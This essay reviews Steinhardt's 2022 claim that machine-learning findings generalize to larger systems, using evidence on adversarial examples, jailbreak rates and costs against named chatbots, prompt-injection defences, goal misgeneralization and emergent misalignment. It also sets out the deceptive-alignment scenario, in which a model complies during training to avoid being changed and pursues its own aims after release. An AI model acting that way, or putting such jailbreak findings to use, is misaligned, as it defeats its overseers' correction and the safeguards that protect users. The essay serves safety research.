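# Jacob Steinhardt's 2022 claim that empirical machine learning findings generalize to future systems

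## What Steinhardt claimed in 2022

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published the blog post *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far* on 1 February 2022. He argued that findings about current AI systems, if researchers choose and interpret them carefully, often hold for much larger systems, including ones with new abilities that nobody designed. Much AI safety research depends on whether he is right, because researchers can only experiment on existing systems, while many of the dangers they worry about would come from systems that do not exist yet.

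The post ended a series, *More Is Different for AI*, which Steinhardt planned to release weekly. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* came out on 11 January 2022, *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* on 18 January, and *ML systems will have weird failure modes* on 26 January.

The systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers (parameters) that training adjusts using data. Developers usually train large networks in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns from data, such as web text, that people have not labelled for a task. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. A large pretrained model may also be able to do a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, with no further training, which is called few-shot learning.

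"Generalize" has two meanings in this debate. A network generalizes when it handles inputs it did not see in training. Steinhardt's title refers to empirical generalization, which is whether a finding about current models stays true of later, larger ones. A finding can generalize in this second sense even if it describes a failure to generalize in the first. For example, the finding that networks misread foreign street signs might hold for decades.

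### Engineering, Philosophy and broken trends

In the introduction to the series, Steinhardt described two camps among people who think about AI risk. The Engineering camp starts from existing systems, looks for problems that are already serious or are minor but likely to grow, and extrapolates. The Philosophy camp starts from the limit of very advanced systems and uses thought experiments. The best known is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Both camps expect systems with the wrong objectives to cause trouble, but only the Philosophy camp is confident that the trouble is large and possibly a threat to human existence. The camps also worry about different kinds of unreliability. The Philosophy camp expects more data to fix a self-driving car that fails on an odd road, and worries more about cases where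 humans cannot supply the right data even in principle.

Steinhardt came from the Engineering side and had moved some way towards the Philosophy side. He told one reader that the default in machine learning was about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and he would prefer something like 50/50. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, a short companion post, he weighted the sources he used for predicting future systems, giving 4 to current machine learning, 3 to complex systems in general, and 2 to thought experiments. He thought it indefensible to weight either current systems or thought experiments five times as heavily as the other. He argued against relying too heavily on current systems in the first parts of the series, and on thought experiments in the February post.

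The early parts of the series are based on emergence, a qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase in scale. The series takes its name from a 1972 essay on the subject by the physicist Philip Anderson. For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, starts a nuclear reaction. Emergence that happens sharply is a phase transition. Steinhardt gave the example of melting ice in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, an October 2021 forerunner of the series. Emergence can also be gradual, like the appearance of smiths and architects as populations grew.

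His best case from machine learning was few-shot learning. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models, few-shot translation climbed from about 5 to 25 on BLEU, a standard quality score, between 100 million and 400 million parameters, although nobody had trained the models for it. Another was "grokking". On certain small logic and mathematics datasets, networks got every training example right after 1,000 steps and nearly every test example wrong. Around step 100,000 their test scores suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps they were almost perfect. Steinhardt counted four major shifts in the history of the field, around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends would break more and more often. Pure extrapolation therefore undermines itself, since one of the trends is that trends break. (He admitted that his list probably suffered from selection bias, and offered to bet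 on more phase transitions anyway.)

*ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* applied this to the fear of deceptive alignment, a hypothesized case in which a model behaves well in training only because it has other aims and knows it is being trained. If such a model acted on its own aims during training, the training procedure would alter it. A model that plans far ahead would therefore do best to give the trainers exactly what they reward, avoid being altered, and pursue its own aims after release. Steinhardt doubted the story as written. A model that really has the intended aims would score just as well in training, so the outcome depends on which of the two the training process favours, and nobody knows which it is. He still expected something roughly like it to be a real risk.

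He closed that post with the example of the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium was inert at 56 layers, but at 57, without supervision, it would have consumed itself within two hours and killed everyone nearby. Fermi knew where the threshold was because he had both a theory and continuous measurements. Steinhardt wrote that AI researchers had neither, and that he hoped to get them by combining the thought experiments with well-chosen empirical ones.

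Steinhardt argued that findings can survive while trends keep breaking because a body of data supports many generalizations, and it takes thought to pick the right one and to see what might stop it from holding. Before GPT-3, for example, a researcher could have concluded that language models need fine-tuning on labelled examples to do a new task well, or that more pretraining reduces the labelled data a model needs. Few-shot learning contradicted the first conclusion but was an extreme case of the second.

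If only "well-chosen" findings carry over, anyone can decide afterwards that a finding that failed was badly chosen, and nothing could refute the thesis. Steinhardt guarded against this by naming his findings in advance.

### What he committed himself to

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Researchers discovered them in 2013, a year after AlexNet, the image classifier that arguably began modern deep learning. Steinhardt counted two qualitative changes in neural networks since then, pretraining and few-shot learning, but as far as he knew, adversarial examples still affected every network. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against itself so that it learns to withstand them, had also remained the main remedy in every architecture and domain, though only a partial one. He concluded that any strategy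 for safe AI must either solve adversarial examples or work in spite of them, and he bet that any solution would have adversarial training as a major component.

A single capable network that withstood years of determined attack would be strong evidence against the universal claim. The bet on the remedy would be wrong if somebody built a robust network without training it on attacks, or with such training playing only a minor part. The bet would gain support if every defence that worked relied on such training, and it would remain unsettled if nobody ever solved the problem.

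Steinhardt based his claim about data efficiency on papers from around 2016. They found that pretrained models needed less task-specific data than randomly initialized ones, and that more and better pretraining data widened this advantage. He bet that in "pretty much any domain" more unsupervised (unlabeled) data would keep reducing the need for supervised data until models came close to information-theoretic limits. He expected this to hold even as models gained new abilities, such as long-term planning.

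The limit follows from the fact that a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. If pretraining leaves a model with N equally plausible readings of a task, the model needs at least log₂ N such labels to settle on one, which means ten labels for 1,024 readings and twenty for about a million. On this picture, pretraining helps by reducing N, and when N is small, a few examples are enough. The claim would gain support if the number of labels needed kept falling in fields far from text and images, and kept falling after models learned to plan. A field where extra unlabelled data stopped helping while models still needed thousands of labels would count against the claim, though its wording, "pretty much any", allows for an exception or two.

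Steinhardt's claim about out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour was a forecast, which he called fuzzy. OOD describes inputs or situations unlike those in the training data. On a scale from 0, where a network in such a situation behaves completely randomly, to 10, where it behaves exactly as intended, he put neural networks at around 8. He limited this estimate to models that are trained on reasonably diverse data and are already accurate on familiar inputs, at something like 97% or higher on a task with two possible answers.

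Steinhardt's claim allows that models may often be wrong. A model that has only seen images from the United States may well misclassify a French street sign, but he expected it to err in one of a few intelligible ways, by ignoring the text or by treating the sign as the American one it most resembles. He described the plausible generalizations as a "fairly low-dimensional space". Because there are few of them, even weak signals about the right behaviour should push the model towards it, and he expected this to remain true as networks became more powerful.

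The forecast combines two claims, that networks extrapolate in a small number of sensible ways and that they mostly extrapolate as intended. A model that reliably generalized in a coherent but unwanted way would confirm the first claim and score badly on the second, and the number 8 doesn't show which claim is at stake. If weak signals can steer a model, unintended weak signals can too. Erratic behaviour from accurate models with diverse training data would refute the forecast, as would mistakes that took large amounts of new data to correct. Six days earlier, Steinhardt had cautioned that although larger models had so far behaved better out of distribution, deceptive alignment was an argument that the trend might eventually reverse.

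The last commitment builds on the previous two. Developers often train models on a reward that reflects human ratings, which invites reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model might learn to fool its raters instead of doing what they want. Steinhardt believed the space of possible behaviours was fairly simple, with "do what humans actually want" among its natural members, so picking out that behaviour would not take many additional bits of information. If fooling raters and doing what they want were just two points in a limitless space, he wrote, nearly all of the space would be bad and the good point would be very hard to find.

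Those bits cannot come from supervising a model's outputs alone, because a deceptive model and an honest one produce the same outputs in training. Steinhardt thought there was a good chance of getting them from interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, if its tools improved on those of 2022. He excluded an AI that is already deceptive and much smarter than humans, because he thought no measurement would be reliable against it.

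This is his most important commitment and the least secure. A model won't necessarily learn a generalization just because it is simple, and "fool people" may be as simple as "do what they want". Confirming the claim would require interpretability tools that can tell the two apart inside a capable model, and training that uses this information to produce the honest generalization. The claim would be much harder to defend if good tools could not tell them apart, or if modest corrections kept failing to shift models from one to the other.

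Steinhardt did not think any of this made safety easy. He wrote that empirical trends give researchers structure they can exploit, which often turns an intractable problem into "only 300,000 hours of work". A footnote calculates that a typical research group of 7.5 full-time people, each working 2,000 hours a year, puts in 15,000 hours a year, so four groups would reach 300,000 hours in five years. That comes to 150 person-years, a small amount of work for a problem of this importance. The figure is hardly a careful estimate, though, since one sentence earlier he had guessed that the concerns in the post would take "perhaps tens of thousands" of researcher-hours.

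### Viruses, bacteria and aliens

Steinhardt conceded that machine learning had not yet grown through many orders of magnitude, so its history offered limited evidence for his claim. He turned to biology for a longer record. The phage group, which founded much of molecular biology, chose to study bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria, because they were the simplest model system available. Most biologists then worked on more complex organisms, and some doubted that anything so simple could teach them much. The group's discoveries included restriction enzymes, on which genetic engineering was built. Jacques Monod later studied the lac operon, a set of genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, and used it to work out the structure of genetic regulatory networks, the systems by which genes switch one another on and off. The essentials carried over from this single-celled organism to humans, who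 have about 30 trillion cells.

The natural objection is that all life shares an ancestry and neural networks do not. Steinhardt had some sympathy with this objection but made two replies. First, he argued that some mechanism makes findings generalize, but that the mechanism is often obvious only in hindsight. If common descent had made the value of studying phages obvious, biologists would not have been sceptical. Second, organisms with a shared ancestry can still differ. Human genes switch one another on and off somewhat differently from bacterial genes, and some microbes have circular genomes, while the human genome is in linear pieces.

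A reader of the post raised a harder objection. The phage group already knew a great deal about humans, the reader argued, so it had some idea of what to look for. The reader thought AI researchers were more like aliens with a wholly different biology who study *E. coli* to learn about the "General Intelligences" of Earth, which they have never met. Those aliens might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two and perceive the world mainly through chemical gradients.

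The comparison is a little unfair, since AI researchers can check old findings against each new generation of models. But it shows that findings about mechanisms can generalize much better than findings about behaviour. The aliens would be right about DNA and about genes that regulate other genes, but wrong about nearly everything humans do, and they could not distinguish the two kinds of finding by studying only the bacterium. Steinhardt's claims about adversarial examples and data efficiency are closer to findings about mechanisms. His claims about out-of-distribution behaviour and about doing what humans want are claims about behaviour, and biology supports them much less.

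Steinhardt returned to the choice of analogy in the series' *Appendix*. He argued that biology resembles machine learning because both study hard-to-understand objects that an optimization process has built from simple parts. The same could be said of economics, whose findings are notorious for failing to hold outside the setting that produced them. He preferred the comparison to biology because controlled experiments on neural networks are quick and easy, and he thought such experiments were the key to finding lawlike behaviour. He added that he could be wrong.

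Steinhardt gave no dates for his four commitments and almost no probabilities. His most precise terms were "I'd bet" and "a good chance", and his 8 out of 10 is a rating, not a probability. The only deadline is in the *Appendix*, where he wrote that a strong indicator would be whether the young science of machine learning uncovered important, robust phenomena "in the next five years", or by about early 2027, and whether these then survived repeated phase transitions. Discoveries from interpretability or ordinary engineering would also count, but he did not say how many would be needed.

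## Adversarial examples and the need for labelled data

Adversarial examples and data efficiency had years of results behind them when Steinhardt wrote, so these two claims are the easiest to check.

### From altered pictures to jailbroken chatbots

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the small change to a picture that would most increase an image classifier's error. They found that a change people could hardly see was enough to make the network misclassify the picture. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that simple linear classifiers had the same weakness, so it was not unique to deep networks.

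Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as a min-max problem. Write θ for the network's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for the θ that solves

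minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make, for example those that shift no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change to a given input that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, developers alternate between the two. They change each input step by step in the direction that raises the current network's loss, pulling the total change back whenever it leaves S, and then train the network to label the altered inputs correctly.

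If the inner maximum is small for an input, no change in S will fool the network on it, but changes outside S still might. Mądry and colleagues' best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks, but accuracy under attack was only 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They still thought that secure networks were "within reach". Seven years later, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 74% on the same photographs and predicted that performance would level off near 90%. Part of the shortfall from 100% comes from the test itself, because people also stopped agreeing with the original label for roughly 10% of the altered pictures. Even so, the oldest and narrowest form of the problem was still unsolved after a decade of work.

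Chatbots brought a new form of adversarial example, the jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak need not resemble an innocent request, and the error is a breach of policy rather than a wrong label. People can also be talked into breaking rules, whereas nobody mistakes a slightly altered image of a panda for another animal. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Steinhardt, Alexander Wei and Nika Haghtalab gave explanations specific to chatbots. Safety training can conflict with a model's training to follow instructions, and it can fail to cover some of the inputs the model can understand.

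The two phenomena do overlap, though. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) altered pictures to make chatbots that accept images produce text they would normally refuse to write, which is almost the same as the 2013 finding. Some automated searches for jailbreaks also follow a model's gradients, as the image attacks do, and the jailbreaks they find can work on other models. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimized attack text on a model with half a billion parameters and found that it also worked on a newer one with 8 billion, though for only 15% of harmful requests.

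Jailbreaks found by such searches are adversarial examples by any reasonable definition. Jailbreaks that work by persuasion fit the term less well, and counting them makes Steinhardt's record look somewhat better than it is. But the finding would still have held for chatbots without them.

### Model size and computing power

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger language models are harder to fool with adversarial examples. They attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, most of which they had fine-tuned for simple classification tasks. Without adversarial training, size helped on some tasks but not on others. When the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. When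 the task was to detect spam, one model was easier to fool than another a fiftieth of its size.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But attackers could recover their success rate by using more computing power. For a model of any given size, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by increasing its own by a factor of less than two. This advantage was smaller against larger models, and if that trend continued for long enough, attacks would need more computing power than defence.

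When Howe and colleagues moved the hostile text a short way from its position in training, the larger models kept most of their resistance, but no model reliably resisted when the text was at the opposite end of the prompt. In terms of the formula, the models became robust inside S and slightly beyond it.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computing power an attacker must use, because counting attempts ignores how much computation each attack needs. They compared versions of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Getting harmful answers to half of the requests took 20 times as much computing power on the larger model with a gradient-based search, but only 2.8 times as much with a less demanding attack that reuses known tricks. The attack using known tricks still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model within ten tries. Extra safety training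 made a small Qwen3 model slightly harder to break with known tricks, but raised the gradient-based search's success rate from 36% to 67%.

None of these attacks was adapted to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 results from Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks around 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original tests, the defences' failure rates had been near zero.

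### Deployed systems

Companies add further safeguards to their commercial chatbots, which could make them much harder to break than a bare research model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks work across a range of malicious requests. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading model and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later.

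That improvement was narrow. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team described one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harms. Scores on a standard science test, a measure of general ability, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition (R² = 0.097). AISI attributed most of the differences to how much effort developers had put into defence.

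The best defences kept improving in 2026. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding a universal attack cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an attack that worked on Grok in every domain cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for either model with its tools would cost more than $14,000. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most automated attacks.

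FAR.AI used a representative set of attacks, deliberately held some back, and assumed an attacker who makes little effort, so it did not certify the two models as secure. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Human experts were still getting past models' safeguards. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described AISI's team getting hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI then blocked the specific attacks it knew of, which may partly explain the model's good result with FAR.AI. But AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks.

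OpenAI's next major model did better again. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it did not refuse still gives an attacker who can try again many chances to succeed, although separate filters may catch some of those requests.

Steinhardt's universal claim still holds, since no capable network has withstood years of determined attack and the strongest recent results come from tests with a limited budget. But breaking the best-defended systems now takes far more time and skill, a change that is missed by asking only whether a model can be broken.

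### The bet on adversarial training

Google's work on Gemini is good evidence for Steinhardt's bet that any solution would rely heavily on adversarial training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines hostile instructions that attackers hide in the emails or web pages a model reads while working for a user. Google ran automated attacks against Gemini, trained it on the results, and kept updating the attacks. Gemini 2.5 became harder to hijack without losing its general abilities, though it was not immune.

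Anthropic took another route in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), placing separate classifiers around the chatbot to screen its inputs and outputs. In automated tests, this cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers' training data included harmful requests that the developers had rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifiers had trained on attacks even if the chatbot had not. The result is therefore not a clear counterexample to the need for adversarial training. Whether the classifiers' training counts as adversarial depends on how strictly one defines the term, because the min-max formula calls for fresh attacks on the current network, and rewriting requests in familiar styles is a weaker test.

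A better counterexample comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). When reasoning models thought for longer before answering, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, even without adversarial training for the tasks studied. There were important exceptions, including harmful requests where the policy left room for interpretation. If longer reasoning had closed those gaps too, Steinhardt's claim would have been hard to defend.

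OpenAI's practice in its products is less clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's robustness to "new robustness safety training techniques", which it does not identify. The company also runs automated attackers against its models and tests each new model on jailbreaks it has found before. Some of those attacks probably end up in the training data, but this is a guess.

Nobody has solved the problem of adversarial examples, so Steinhardt's bet is unsettled, but it still looks good, at least if training a filter on attacks counts as adversarial training. His description of adversarial training as the main remedy in every domain is less accurate now, because the best-defended chatbots also depend on filters, monitoring and quick repairs. Outsiders cannot tell how much each defence contributes.

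### Learning from fewer labels

A year before Steinhardt claimed that more unlabelled data reduces the need for labels, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) had published a formula for something similar in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on code in the Python programming language, and asked how much extra Python a model without pretraining would have needed to do equally well. When Python was scarce, the answer was roughly

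T = 19,000 × F^0.18 × P^0.38

where T is the extra data and F the fine-tuning data, both in characters, and P is the number of parameters. For example, pretraining gives a model with 100 million parameters and 1 million characters of Python the equivalent of about 250 million characters more. The formula supports Steinhardt only indirectly, since it has no term for the amount of pretraining data, and Python code is not labelled data in the usual sense. Hernandez and colleagues also found that pretraining could do harm when the model was small and Python was plentiful.

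By 2025 the number of examples had become very small. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Together with a method for making the model reason for longer, this raised its score on a hard mathematics competition from 27% to 57%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 questions brought no substantial further gain. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) got a similar score with 817 examples. An older model of the same size, with worse pretraining, scored only about 10% after training on the same examples. This comparison is close to a direct test of Steinhardt's claim, and the result supports it.

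In the most extreme case, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small mathematics model by repeatedly rewarding it for solving a single problem. The model's score on a standard test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, which matched the result of training on about 1,200 problems.

These counts slightly understate how much supervision the models received. A worked solution can run to thousands of words and carries far more information than a yes-or-no label, and a model that attempts one problem thousands of times receives thousands of rewards. The pretraining data is also less raw than "unlabelled" suggests. Howe and colleagues note that larger models wrote much of it for Qwen2.5, the model family used in all three results.

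A more serious objection is that such training teaches the model almost nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability, and the training mostly made it reason in code more often, a habit from pretraining. Training with random rewards largely failed on models from two other families, Llama and OLMo.

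This is less damaging to Steinhardt's claim than it sounds, because a model should need only a weak push if pretraining has left it with few plausible readings of a task. But while the small datasets show that a few examples can bring out an ability the model gained in pretraining, they provide little evidence about tasks for which it gained no such ability.

More pretraining is not always better, either. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters. After the same fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They concluded that the extra pretraining had made the parameters more sensitive to any later change. The study did not measure how many labels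 each version needed, and a billion parameters is tiny by current standards. Still, the trend Steinhardt described probably requires models to grow along with their data.

### Robots and cells

"Pretty much any domain" is the boldest part of the claim, and most of the evidence for it in 2022 came from text and images. Robotics is a useful test because recordings of robots are scarce while ordinary video is abundant. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings with no task labels or rewards. The model could then control robot arms in two laboratories it had never seen, picking up objects and putting them where a target picture showed them. It planned by predicting the results of possible movements and choosing among them. Steinhardt had expected his trend to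 survive the arrival of good long-term planning, and this result modestly supports him, though the plans were short and the tasks simple.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports a model that learned new short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. But the model had already trained on thousands of hours of expert demonstrations, so unlabelled data alone doesn't explain why it needed so few new ones.

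The evidence from single-cell biology is less favourable to Steinhardt. Several groups have pretrained models on measurements of gene activity in tens of millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting the effects of switching genes on or off. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), writing in *Nature Methods*, compared five such models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple baselines. In one test, researchers had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. None beat a baseline that added up the effects of the two single genes.

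The researchers also put what the models had learned about genes into a simple linear model. Pretraining on the large cell collections helped very little, while pretraining on the results of switching genes off in a different type of cell helped a good deal more. The original models may have failed because data on undisturbed cells contains little information about the effects of interference, however much of it there is. This looks like one of the exceptions that Steinhardt's wording allows, at least for the models and the task in the study. His rule would be safer if it required the unlabelled data to bear on the question the labels are meant to answer.

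## How models behave in situations their training did not cover

Steinhardt predicted that networks would extrapolate reasonably outside their training distribution, that only a small set of extrapolations would be plausible, and that weak signals would be enough to select the right one. Later evidence mostly supports the claim that the set is small, but it is less encouraging about whether a network ends up with the right extrapolation.

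A network can still behave badly when training leaves only a small set of plausible policies. Suppose there are two, one good and one bad. A single yes-or-no label could determine which one the network follows, but only if it covers a case where the policies differ. If both score perfectly on every training example, even a million examples cannot distinguish them, and the network learns whichever is easier.

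### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately created this situation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They presented the work at a conference in 2022, but the first version predates Steinhardt's post. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the far right, next to a wall. Getting the coin and running to the right therefore earned the same reward.

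In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. The agent picked up some coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.5%).

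When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often, and higher percentages made it do so more often still. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

This is good evidence that weak signals can select the right behaviour, but the signal was weak only as a share of training, since 2% of the replication's 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels. The researchers also had to know that the coin's position mattered. CoinRun generates a new layout for every level, so the training data was already diverse in most respects, but not in the one that separated the two goals. Steinhardt's condition that the training data be "reasonably diverse" is therefore hard to check without knowing which goals the data must distinguish between.

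Weak signals had less effect in another experiment, where a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then placed it at random within a region around that corner. Heading for the corner no longer always worked, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

There also turned out to be more than two plausible goals in CoinRun. The agent had one component that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned "reach the wall" and the component choosing actions had learned "run right", which are both reasonable but wrong extrapolations from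 the training levels.

### Unfamiliar inputs and weak supervisors

Two studies from 2023 gave more support to Steinhardt's optimism. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues gave networks inputs that were less and less like their training data. The predictions tended to drift towards a constant, rather than becoming erratic and overconfident as many researchers expected. This constant was often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. If a third of the training pictures showed cats, for example, that guess would give "cat" a probability of one third. The researchers attributed the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker internal signals, so that the parts of the network that do not depend on the input dominate.

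This behaviour is predictable, though not necessarily intended. A cautious guess suits a system that can ask for help, but not one that has to act. In 2024, Kang and other colleagues found a related pattern in language models. When a model makes up an answer to an unfamiliar question, the answer tends to resemble those its fine-tuning data gave for unfamiliar material. If those answers were "I don't know", the model tends to give that answer too. This fits Steinhardt's picture well, since a limited part of the data steers how the model handles questions beyond its knowledge.

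OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) asked what a strong model learns from a supervisor that makes mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, as a stand-in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the gap the student closed:

share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

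If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 consistently beat its supervisor. With an extra training term that favored its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to doing what humans want.

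In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained a model without outside supervision. The model searched for the set of labels it found most consistent with one another, and was then trained on them. This matched training on correct labels for checking mathematics, judging truthfulness and comparing the helpfulness of answers. But the method works only for concepts already salient to the model, and cannot discover an arbitrary personal preference.

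### Emergent misalignment

Models can pick out harmful concepts just as easily. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the well-known figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected the result.

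Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, although a reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

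They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They picked out the ten features, of 2.1 million in GPT-4o, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful one tended to be active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other features become less active, and that restoring certain ones can re-align the model.

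Finding a handful of powerful features among millions supports Steinhardt's idea of a low-dimensional space, but researchers disagree about how few directions matter. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. The directions' similarity scores were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this isn't true of every dataset. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

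Li and colleagues could also predict which questions would get misaligned answers. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful when the question was further from the fine-tuning data, as measured in the original model's internal representation (average correlation −0.73). Models that were only prompted to act evil did not consistently show this pattern. The set of plausible generalizations may still be small, but it looks more complicated than a choice between a good character and an evil one.

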